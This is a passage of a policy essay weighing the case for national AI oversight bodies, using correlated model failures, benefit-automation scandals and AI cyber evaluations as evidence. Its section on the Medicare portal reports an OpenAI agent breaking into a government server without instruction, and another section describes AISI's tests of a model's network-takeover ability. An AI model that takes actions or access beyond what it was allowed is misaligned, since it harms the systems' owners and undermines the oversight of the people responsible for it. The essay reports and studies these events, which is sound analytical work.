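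Now suppose all 100 hospitals use the same model, and it also fails on 1% of days. Each hospital still averages one failure every 100 days, but the failures now happen at all 100 hospitals on the same day, three or four times a year.

If hospitals shared one AI model instead of using separate ones, and each hospital's own risk of failure stayed the same, a hospital manager would see no difference, but the public would, because the hospitals could all fail at once. If one hospital has to cancel its operations, its neighbours can take the urgent patients, but if they all cancel, the patients have nowhere to go. Sharing a model increases the total damage only when harm grows faster than the number of failures, as it does here. If a hundred shops lost the use of an AI that writes their advertisements, it would hardly matter whether they lost it on the same day.

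Real cases usually fall between these extremes, because organisations use several models that have some weaknesses in common. For *n* organisations that each fail with probability *p* on a given day, where *ρ* is the correlation between any two organisations' failures, the variance of the daily number of failures is

*np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

With 100 hospitals and a 1% failure rate, the variance in the number of failures is 0.99 if failures are independent (*ρ* = 0) and 99 if all the hospitals share one model (*ρ* = 1). A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 10.8. So even without a monopoly, a little similarity between models means that many more hospitals fail on a bad day.

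Sharing a model can also make failures rarer, because a large developer can afford better engineers than 100 hospitals can. If its model failed on 0.1% of days instead of 1%, the average number of failures would drop by nine-tenths. A single correction would also fix a fault everywhere. A government that forced every hospital to choose a different model could easily make patients worse off.

Faults in ordinary software have already disrupted several industries at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

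### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Shared errors of judgement are harder to notice than a crash, because organisations that compare their results will find that they match. Researchers call heavy reliance on the same system *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a region that grows only one crop.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), showed mathematically that widespread use of the same algorithm can do harm even when the algorithm doesn't malfunction. In their model, employers choose in turn from the same pool of applicants. If the second employer ranks the applicants independently, it may spot a good one whom the first overlooked. If both use the same algorithm, the second takes the next name on the same list, which contains the same mistakes. Each employer may do better by adopting the algorithm, because it is more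 accurate than the employer's own judgement, yet together they can end up with worse hires than if neither had adopted it. The proof shows that this can happen under certain assumptions, but not how often it does.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), by Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, compared commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. It found that all the available systems got the same cases wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent. A person whose case every system gets wrong gains nothing by switching to a competitor.

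Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues tested over 350 language models for *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but larger and more accurate models also tended to make the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them. A bank that checks one leading model's answers with another is therefore getting a less independent check than it thinks. The 60% figure comes from models that are now old, answering exam questions rather than making loan decisions, so it doesn't measure today's risk.

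Financial authorities have raised the same concern. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board listed reliance on a few suppliers and increasingly similar market behaviour among the main ways AI could make finance less stable. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a common weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. An earlier survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority found that the three most common outside suppliers made up 44% of all the model providers that financial firms named. AI-assisted cyberattacks, which worry the Financial Stability Board's chair, could also hit many banks at once if those banks run the same vulnerable software.

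Failures can also spread between systems that have nothing in common. In the July 2026 *AI Safety Forum* address, Minister Charlton compared AI agents to city traffic, in which every driver can follow the rules and still end up in gridlock. If one company's purchasing agent negotiates with another's sales agent, a false statement or a malicious instruction can pass from one to the next, and no single organisation can see the whole chain. The Australian Government says Australia's institute has finished a project on such risks with the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. It's too early to say how common these failures will be.

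Governments mostly lack information about which firms depend on the same AI model. The main business surveys cover whether firms use AI and what for, but not which firms share a model. A bank regulator could find this out for banks and a health regulator for hospitals, but neither would automatically learn that the two sectors had the same supplier. This gap is the strongest reason that widespread use provides for a central body. The body might not need to be new or large, but it would need the right to ask for the information.

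### Whether oversight builds trust, and trust builds adoption

Charlton's argument from trust appeals to governments because it means they don't have to choose between protection and growth. If safety makes people trust AI and trust makes them use it, a country can have more of both. He told the July forum that safety was "not the brake on the AI opportunity" but "the enabler". Advocates outside government have made the same case. The *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* from the Minderoo Foundation, a charity, carries the words "Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption." on its cover.

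An AI safety body can increase AI adoption through greater trust only if people distrust AI, their distrust is holding adoption back, and the body reduces that distrust.

There is good evidence that people distrust AI, at least in Australia. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. According to Charlton, only 30% of Australians believed that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, the lowest share of any country in the survey. Only 36% were willing to trust AI, and 78% were worried about bad outcomes. 55% said they had benefited from it, compared with 73% worldwide.

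It's much less clear that this distrust is what keeps businesses from using AI. When the ONS asked British businesses in June 2026 what had prevented or delayed adoption, 41% of those with ten or more staff reported no barriers at all. Firms most often mentioned a lack of expertise. Between 7% and 14% mentioned cost, and fewer mentioned their employees' concerns or regulation. The question wouldn't fully capture distrust among customers, and the British results may not apply to Australia. Still, if distrust were the main obstacle, it would probably show up more clearly in the answers. Training might increase adoption more than an AI safety institute would.

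People can also use a technology without trusting it. Many drivers follow a satnav while expecting it to be wrong sometimes, and a worker may use a chatbot every day because their manager wants faster reports. Rising use is therefore weak evidence of trust.

Comparisons between countries don't settle the matter either. The Policymaker's *Is trust the missing lever in Australia's AI policy?* describes weaker AI start-up activity in countries where the public is more worried about science and technology, such as Armenia and South Africa. But these countries differ from richer ones in many other ways, including how much money investors have, and founding AI companies is different from using their products. AI use also varies widely within the EU, even though the AI Act covers all member states. In 2025, 42% of Danish businesses used AI, compared with only 5.2% of Romanian ones. Much of the Act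 had not taken effect by then, so the comparison can't show whether regulation helps or hurts, but it does suggest that other factors, probably including wealth and digital skills, matter much more.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that an AI safety body would raise trust. Australians seem to want such a body. The *Australian AI Policy White Paper*, an advocacy document, reports that 86% support a new regulatory body. But people who want a regulator may not change their behaviour once it exists. The white paper also describes a "2.6x opportunity from higher trust", but this figure is based on the difference between faster and slower adoption, so it would measure the value of trust only if trust caused that difference.

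No study seems to have measured trust or adoption before and after a government set up an AI safety body, or compared otherwise similar countries with and without one. Researchers could gather some of that evidence in Australia by repeating the Melbourne and KPMG survey, which came out before the institute existed, to see whether opinion has moved. Preferably, they would also ask whether people have heard of the institute, since most probably haven't.

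Much of the distrust that Charlton described also has little to do with the safety of AI models. He said Australians suspected that the profits would go overseas while the costs to jobs, privacy and power bills stayed at home. As his main warning, he pointed to the United States, where opposition to data centres had blocked an estimated $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion. Opponents there were worried about electricity prices and water, which an institute would not affect by testing frontier models.

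A testing body that does its job may reduce trust in AI for a while. Britain's institute reported that all five frontier models it tested for cheating had cheated, which gave readers no reason to feel reassured. It's better to distrust an unreliable system than to rely on it. The danger is that an institute could make people more confident in products that are no safer, and so less careful. A body judged by adoption has some reason to be reassuring. The sensible aim is to make AI trustworthy, and a government can defend that aim without promising that adoption will follow.

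### Spread multiplies the benefits too

Wider use of AI increases its benefits as well as its harms. Ayres has made this point himself, saying in a line Charlton quoted at the institute's opening that the biggest risk "may be being left behind". If the average use of AI does more good than harm, wider use makes a country better off overall, and the benefit lost to a rule that slows adoption also grows with the number of users.

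For now, both sides of this argument rest largely on forecasts. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Similarly, 95.7% of American businesses told the Census Bureau in the winter of 2025–26 that AI had not changed their number of employees, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases, according to Tabarrok. These figures are averages across firms that mostly use AI lightly, so they are a poor measure of what a heavy user gains.

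How widely AI is used affects what kind of oversight is worth paying for. Suppose a rule costs each business that uses AI £1,000 a year in paperwork. The total would be £10 million for 10,000 businesses and £1 billion for a million, with most of the £1 billion coming from firms like a hotel that uses AI for its menus. If a government body instead tests a model once, before release, the test costs the same however many businesses use the model, while the benefit of catching a serious fault grows with the number of users.

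As AI spreads, testing models at the developer becomes more worthwhile, but only for finding faults in the model itself. A model that is safe for summarising meetings may be unsafe for choosing drug doses, and tests before release can't cover every use that businesses will find for it.

### Electricity, software and aviation

Sceptics of a dedicated body can point out that other technologies have become widespread without a regulator of their own. No single agency oversees software. Medical regulators check the software in pacemakers, aviation authorities check the software in aircraft, and no regulator checks the software in most video games. Oversight of electricity is similarly divided at the point of use. Separate rules cover house wiring and toasters, and workplace inspectors deal with exposed cables on building sites.

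Australian ministers have drawn on several of these comparisons, which support different approaches to oversight. Charlton said in July that AI was becoming "a general-purpose technology, like electricity", which fits his preference for leaving AI to the regulators of each field. In the same month, Computer Weekly reported, Albanese complained that Australia had so far dealt with AI issue by issue and sector by sector. He compared his new national standards to the country's approach to civil aviation in the 1920s. But aviation is a single industry with its own machines, pilots and airports, so its regulator has a clearly defined scope. A comparable AI regulator would have to oversee AI in schools, banks, farms and hospitals, where other regulators already work.

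Electricity is the closer comparison, but it only partly supports the sceptics. Toasters and building sites have separate overseers, but the grid that connects them has specialised ones, because a fault there can cut power to all of them at once. In August 2003 a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Reliability standards for the American grid were voluntary until 2005, when Congress made them mandatory and put the existing federal energy regulator in charge of enforcing them instead of creating a new agency.

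## AI in public services as a reason for oversight

Government agencies both use and oversee AI. Tax offices use it to choose which returns to check, and hospitals use it to read scans. When one of these systems goes wrong, the people it harms are often in a worse position than a company's customers.

People can't switch to a rival tax office the way they can apply to another bank if they dislike one bank's automated loan decisions, so a public agency can treat people badly for years without losing any business. Its decisions also carry legal force. A benefits agency that thinks someone owes it money can often deduct the amount from their next payment, whereas a company usually has to go to court if the person refuses to pay.

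An automated system also repeats its mistakes across all the cases it handles. A caseworker who misreads a rule gets only their own cases wrong, and a colleague may notice. If an automated system wrongly rejects 1% of a million claims, 10,000 claimants lose money they are entitled to, and many of them will be too ill, poor or busy to appeal. The minister who would have to order an investigation sits in the same cabinet as the minister whose department bought the system.

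Governments face checks that companies don't. Courts can overturn unlawful decisions, auditors and ombudsmen can demand documents, and ministers have to answer to parliament. The argument for a new body therefore depends partly on how well those checks work when AI makes or shapes a decision.

### How much AI governments use

Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% were already using AI, typically for one or two purposes, while 70% were testing or planning uses. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office counted 1,110 uses at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. A wider federal inventory for 2024, which left out the military and the intelligence agencies, listed more than 2,000 uses. Agencies classed about 350 of them as affecting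 people's rights or safety.

In 2024, 70 Dutch public organisations reported 433 AI systems to the Netherlands Court of Audit. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only 5% appeared in the government's public register of algorithms.

Governments almost certainly use more AI now than they did then. Many uses are mundane, though, so a high count isn't necessarily alarming. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits and runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, lists several in *How we use Artificial Intelligence*. Its tools check whether an uploaded document has missing pages, sort scanned images and pick out themes in customer feedback. Officials can also leave something dangerous out of an inventory if they don't think of it as AI.

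### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare in advance, based on their estimated income and hours of care, and settles the account later. In 2013 the Dutch public learned that gangs had been using Bulgarian citizens to claim benefits fraudulently, and politicians demanded tougher checks.

That year the tax authority began using a self-learning model to give applications a risk score. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff checked the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the system didn't show why a particular family had been selected. Independently of the model, investigators also targeted whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency.

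The authority often stopped payments to parents under investigation while they looked for old invoices and bank statements. It read the law to mean that a parent who couldn't prove they had paid their own share of the costs lost the entire allowance. Someone who had received €15,000 and couldn't account for €500 could owe the full €15,000. If officials also decided that the parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, they refused a normal repayment plan. Families lost their savings, and some lost their homes.

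The ordinary checks worked slowly. The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in 2017, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Journalists and a few persistent members of parliament uncovered much of the rest of the scandal. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the following month. By 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

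The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it €2.75 million. In January 2023 the regulator opened a unit to coordinate the supervision of algorithms, with a first-year budget of about €1 million. The unit looks for risks across sectors, publishes regular reports and helps other regulators agree on standards, but it received no new enforcement powers.

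Such a unit might well have questioned the model's use of nationality years earlier. It would have had much less influence over how much families had to repay, which depended on how officials and judges interpreted a statute. A perfectly fair model would have spread suspicion more evenly, but families would still have been ruined over missing receipts.

### Whether an AI safety body would have caught Robodebt

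Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler technology. From 2015 the government compared the yearly income employers reported to the tax office with the income people on benefits reported every fortnight. When the figures didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the system divided the yearly figure by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost their job, and lived on benefits from January to June. They correctly reported no income for those six months. The system spread the A$26,000 over the whole year, which came to A$1,000 a fortnight and made it look as if they had been working while on benefits. They then had to find payslips that might be several years old to prove that they owed nothing.

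Officials had used averaging before, but staff had checked individual cases. Automation raised the number of interventions from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. According to the Federal Court judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

A testing institute like Britain's would have had no reason to examine the scheme, because it used no advanced model and arguably no AI. An auditor without special expertise could have found the fault in an afternoon by checking a hundred real payslips.

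Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation. In March 2017 a tribunal member ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, but decisions at that level were unpublished and set no precedent, so the agency could accept the loss and keep using the method against everyone else. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the same year but did not rule on whether the scheme was lawful, and a royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman. The government did not concede the legal point in court until November 2019.

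Australia had adequate law, and officials avoided complying with it. A new body would have helped only if it could have obtained the legal advice, published its findings and perhaps suspended the debts. Existing overseers could also have been given those powers. In 2023 the royal commission recommended that the government consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. The case is a good argument for a dedicated auditor of automated government, whose remit would have to include systems that use simple arithmetic as well as AI. It lends little support to creating an institute that tests frontier models.

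### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

AI can also harm public services that never chose to use it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs one such case from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending during an internal exercise. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health institute, then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website for health statistics.

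An AI agent made a government website's server carry out instructions without a password. It read parts of the program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records or kept access to the system. The Associated Press reports that the information it took has since become public. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* describes this as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction.

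OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email arrived.

The prime minister's office learned of the breach roughly three months after it happened. OpenAI took about 54 days to document the incident and another 29 to tell anyone in Australia, and the information then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office from elsewhere in the Australian government. A legal deadline for reporting could have removed most of the 29 days. It could have shortened the first 54 only if the company also had to watch its agents more closely, and the government was responsible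 for the last nine. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised on 28 September for both the unauthorised access and its response.

Albanese ordered a rapid review. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations but withheld the report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* found that the timing and method of OpenAI's notice were inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures worked for malicious attacks but were "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Because nobody knew how novel the breach was, officials were slow to consider its wider implications.

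Several of the recommendations are cautious. The third is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting deadlines for AI safety incidents. Others would bring government and developers closer together by exchanging staff and encouraging companies to do research in Australia. This makes some sense because developers know most about their own models, but it fits poorly with a plan to punish the same companies.

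### Australia's planned regulator

The regulator that Albanese announced on the same day would enforce six duties, which So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, lists. Frontier AI companies would have to:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and reduce major risks from their models
- report cybersecurity incidents to the government
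- allow independent assessment of their models
- publish and maintain safety and security frameworks
- adapt as the standards change

The regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies, but the government has not said how large they would be. The existing AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments of models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Both bodies would need capable staff, and Prins Ralson, the head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where those people are.

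The first duty matters most for an incident like the one in June. A regulator that examined only products on sale would have missed the agent, because OpenAI was using it internally. The duty to report incidents would have shortened the delay. Neither duty would have fixed the weakness in the government's server, which a human attacker might also have found.

The review also suggested a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". It isn't clear whether the June breach broke any Australian law. Hacking offences usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and nobody seems to have told the agent to break in. Under the proposed offence, a court would instead ask whether the developer had taken reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. That would close the gap, although courts would have to decide which steps are reasonable when developers cannot fully predict what their models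 will do.

Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, thinks the regulator will be effective only if Australia attracts some of the computing used to train frontier models. This seems too strong, since companies that want Australian customers have a reason to cooperate. But her point applies to inspection, because Australian officials can't easily visit a training run in California and may have to rely on the developer's own records.

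### The attack on Britain's benefits department

In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said a breach like Australia's was likely, "if not inevitable", in the UK, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK AI Minister Kanishka Narayan Says an OpenAI Medicare-Style Breach Is Likely* (2026). On the night of 26 November, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, detected an attack on its systems and took several online services down as a precaution. Inquisitr's *DWP confirms cyber attack as Universal Credit portal stays down* (2026) reports that 8.4 million people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, could not reach their online accounts.

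Unlike the Medicare breach, the cyberattack on the British government was deliberate. Ministers think the attackers used AI, but they have published no evidence and have varied in how certain they sound. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, first told MPs that the attack's speed and nature "does indicate" the use of AI tools, then said later in the same answer that the government was confirming it. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the evidence "suggested" it.

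| Question | Established | Suspected or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Someone deliberately tried to gain unauthorised access | Who did it |
| Role of AI | Nothing in public beyond ministers' statements | Ministers believe AI tools helped; whether people directed each step is unknown |
| Personal data | Some affected systems held it | Officials had found no evidence of theft by 30 November, but were still investigating |
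| Payments | The DWP said that it was making regular payments as normal | Some claimants reported late or missing money |
| Online services | Universal Credit accounts were back by 3 December | How long access would remain unreliable |

*UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* (Bureau of AI, 2026) reports late payments and says that the government moved 600 civil servants to the phone lines. *Universal Credit is back online, but the DWP warns of more disruption* (Peters, 2026) reports that the accounts were back online and that the DWP warned access might be intermittent.

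Claimants affected by the cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had no other provider to turn to. Citizens Advice's *If you've been affected by the DWP cyber attack* explained how to backdate a new claim and how to avoid a sanction (a cut in benefits for missing a requirement). Someone who can't report a change in their circumstances may lose part of their income.

An AI safety body may not have been able to stop the attackers, even if investigators confirm that they used AI. If they used a public model, better safeguards might have slowed them down. If they used an open-weight model on their own computers, no developer could have intervened. And if they entered through a flaw that the department already knew about, the remedy was to fix it.

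### Whether governments should repair their own systems first

Critics can reasonably ask why a government that mishandles its own automation should be trusted to supervise anyone else's. Most of the damage in the Dutch and Australian benefit scandals came from ordinary failures of government, which have ordinary remedies. A procurement contract could require the supplier to hand over test results and explain how the system reaches decisions. An auditor could compare error rates between groups before the system is launched. An appeal could pause collection of a disputed debt, and a tribunal that repeatedly found the same fault could refer it to someone with the power to stop the scheme.

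Australia's national auditor found in 2024 that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective". The agency was also not well placed to keep services running after a major breach, according to Information Age's *govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident*. Services Australia agreed to all ten recommendations addressed to it and may have improved since. Still, the finding makes it harder to agree with Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, who said after the Medicare breach that Australians should feel "an enormous sense of confidence" in the agencies that oversee the country's cybersecurity.

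Official advice to Australian agencies also stresses fixing security basics. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era* warns that frontier AI makes known flaws and ageing systems more dangerous and could create a "vulnerability storm". iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that, according to the same advice, agencies don't need the most advanced models to protect themselves. In January 2026 the British government admitted that its long-standing approach to government cybersecurity had failed and that it would miss its 2030 target for securing public bodies against known weaknesses.

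The objection is right that much of the money should go to repairs, but it is a weaker reason to delay a reporting duty. A perfectly secured Medicare website would have kept this agent out, but Australia would not have learned from it that OpenAI's agents were breaking into websites, and the next target might have been a small charity. A country can pay for repairs and a reporting duty at the same time, as Britain is trying to do. Its latest budget includes another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-based cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

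However, testing AI models and replacing old government software compete for staff. An engineer who tests models for a safety institute is not available to replace an old benefits system, and ministers may find an institute more appealing to announce than ten years of software maintenance.

### Whether a government body can oversee the government

Agencies that supervise their own AI have reasons to be lenient. The AI policy statement of PSR, a small Australian agency, makes PSR's own general manager accountable for its use of AI (ANU Cybernetics hosts a copy). Two of the statement's paragraphs about responsibility are labelled "Template language". Naming an accountable official is better than naming nobody, but it doesn't provide an independent check.

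The rapid review had a similar weakness. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that Services Australia and the AI Safety Institute both helped to carry it out. Services Australia's own response, however, was part of what needed examining. Both bodies had the technical knowledge, and the review did criticise government procedures. But the day-by-day account of the delay became public because an independent-minded senator, Fatima Payman, requested the documents and the minister tabled them in parliament. The documents also showed that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready.

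Public bodies that ministers don't control can hold governments to account. Australia's national auditor reports to parliament, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the country's tax office. The fine was a weak sanction because it moved public money from one part of the state to another. Publishing the findings, or ordering an agency to stop using a system, would probably be more effective.

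Independent oversight also needs rules that cover the government itself. Britain's new cybersecurity bill would tighten the duties on providers of essential services such as health, energy and water, but the government has promised only to review whether they should apply to its own services. Australia's planned duties would apply to frontier AI companies. Nothing announced so far would let the new regulator inspect an agency's own automated decisions, so a second Robodebt would fall outside its remit. The attorney-general is to draw up rules for such decisions, but someone outside the agencies would still have to check that the agencies follow them.

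## Why governments want AI expertise of their own

Governments have to understand AI systems to check them, but many of the people who understand frontier AI best work for the companies that sell it. A model's developer knows more about it than anyone else, but also has an interest in how dangerous the government thinks it is. The developer might play down a risk to avoid new rules, or exaggerate one to make its model sound powerful or to encourage strict rules that may hurt smaller rivals more.

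The public-knowledge argument for a dedicated body is that governments need technical knowledge to make good decisions about AI, and a few companies hold most of it. A government that can't check those companies' statements can't tell a warning from marketing. The argument holds even if AI isn't very dangerous, because a government that wrongly believes in a danger can waste a lot of money and keep useful products from people who need them.

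### Measuring AI the way governments measure inflation

Whittlestone and Clark (2021) made an early version of the argument that governments should depend less on companies in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Jess Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark worked at Anthropic, itself an AI company.

Whittlestone and Clark pointed out that governments measure inflation in order to manage the economy. On AI, governments mostly called experts together when something seemed to be going wrong, which was too slow. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure AI repeatedly. Their main example was *Gender Shades*, a 2018 project that tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that they worked less well for some combinations of gender and skin type. IBM improved its system in response. But a single audit can't show whether next year's version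 is better or worse. If repeated tests showed that tools for attacking computers were improving faster than tools for defending them, for instance, a government could move research money towards defence.

Whittlestone and Clark also predicted that without such monitoring, companies would release harmful products that governments had no tools to deal with, surprised politicians would pass rushed, badly informed laws, and industry would pay for measurements that suited its own interests. Australia's response to the Medicare breach partly fits the second prediction, since a surprised government promised a regulator within two months, though it held a review first and has not yet passed a law.

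Their assumption that officials would test products already on the market, with no more access than an ordinary customer, is now outdated. Developers use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all, so a government that tests only products on sale learns late what the most advanced models can do. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, therefore proposes requiring developers to report model capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks, and legally protecting employees who raise concerns. Otherwise, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. The paper concedes that researchers have only begun to work out which threats to look for, and that standard tests often miss important abilities.

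### "Minimise surprise"

Britain's institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose models it now tests. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

The Frontier AI Taskforce, the institute's predecessor, described itself that autumn as "a start-up inside government". It hired Jade Leung, now the institute's chief technology officer, from OpenAI and signed up 11 partner organisations with expertise in subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.

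When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the government's founding paper gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The institute would evaluate advanced systems, research safety and share information with ministers, companies and other countries.

AISI is now a directorate of Britain's science and technology ministry. It tests models before and after release, tells developers about the weaknesses it finds, and works with the NCSC and defence scientists, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Being inside a ministry gives its staff easy access to ministers but also lets ministers redefine its job, as they did in 2025 when they dropped bias from its work.

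Minimising surprise is a limited aim, because a government can see a danger coming and still do nothing. Leung told The Star that the slowness of governments compared with the technology kept her up at night. A fair test of the institute is whether ministers learned something important from it that they couldn't have learned from a press release, and whether they then acted differently.

### The evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

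On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it said could find flaws in "every major operating system and every major web browser". The law firm Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* reports that the company withheld the model from general release and gave access only to a small number of chosen users, including AISI. Anthropic also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Someone who distrusted Anthropic could read all of this as advertising, since refusing to sell a product can make it sound impressive.

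*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at most of the expert-level tasks. But each of these tasks tests a skill in isolation, so for the second kind AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to get from initial reconnaissance to full control of the network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours.

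Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Its performance was still improving near the cap, so an attacker with more money to spend would probably do better.

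With only ten attempts, three successes would be unsurprising for a model whose true success rate was anywhere between about 7% and 65%. The average number of steps is steadier evidence because it also uses the failed attempts.

The network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it, it lacked some common security tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute (AISI) concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems once it was inside the network, but that it was uncertain how the model would do against good defences. The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. AISI warned against taking comfort from that failure, because the model got stuck among the office computers and never properly tried the industrial part.

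That caution was justified. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by mid-May a newer version had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

Some people still thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. This is a good objection to treating Anthropic's model as uniquely dangerous, but it isn't reassuring, because a danger is harder to contain when two companies' models pose it. AISI could help with this question in a way that neither company could, because it ran the same tests on both companies' models and sold neither.

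### From the test to a letter to businesses

On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic's announcement, two British ministers published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). The ministers reported that AISI had found Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. They asked company boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting and plan for a serious incident. They also urged businesses to get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme of basic protections, and sign up for the NCSC's free warnings.

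The ministers described AISI's findings less carefully than AISI had. They didn't mention that the test network had no defenders, and they wrote that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months. AISI's February estimate was 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and it covered only cyber capabilities. Unless the ministers had seen a newer figure, they rounded it down. Doubling every four months means eightfold growth in a year, compared with almost sixfold at AISI's estimated rate.

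The mistake, if it was one, did little harm because the advice was worth following anyway. Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that the same steps protect against ordinary attacks. A company with out-of-date software should update it even if Mythos is overhyped. The evaluation gave ministers a reason to repeat familiar advice urgently, and to believe it was urgent. Ten runs on an undefended network would have been weak evidence for banning a model or delaying its release.

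### The letter of 29 November 2026

In November the AI Security Institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the use of AI to build new AI, which is much harder to test. AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones, and a better model can do more of that work. In the extreme case, called *recursive self-improvement*, AI would build more capable AI without any human involvement. That hasn't happened. The institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, explains that AI agents write code, repair research systems and run experiments, and in some projects propose ideas of their own, but people still set the priorities and judge the results.

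de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, drew much of their evidence from the companies. The table combines figures given by Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, with others from the German blog post ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026).

| Evidence in the letter | Who supplied it | What it leaves open |
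|---|---|---|
| AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic | What counts as leading |
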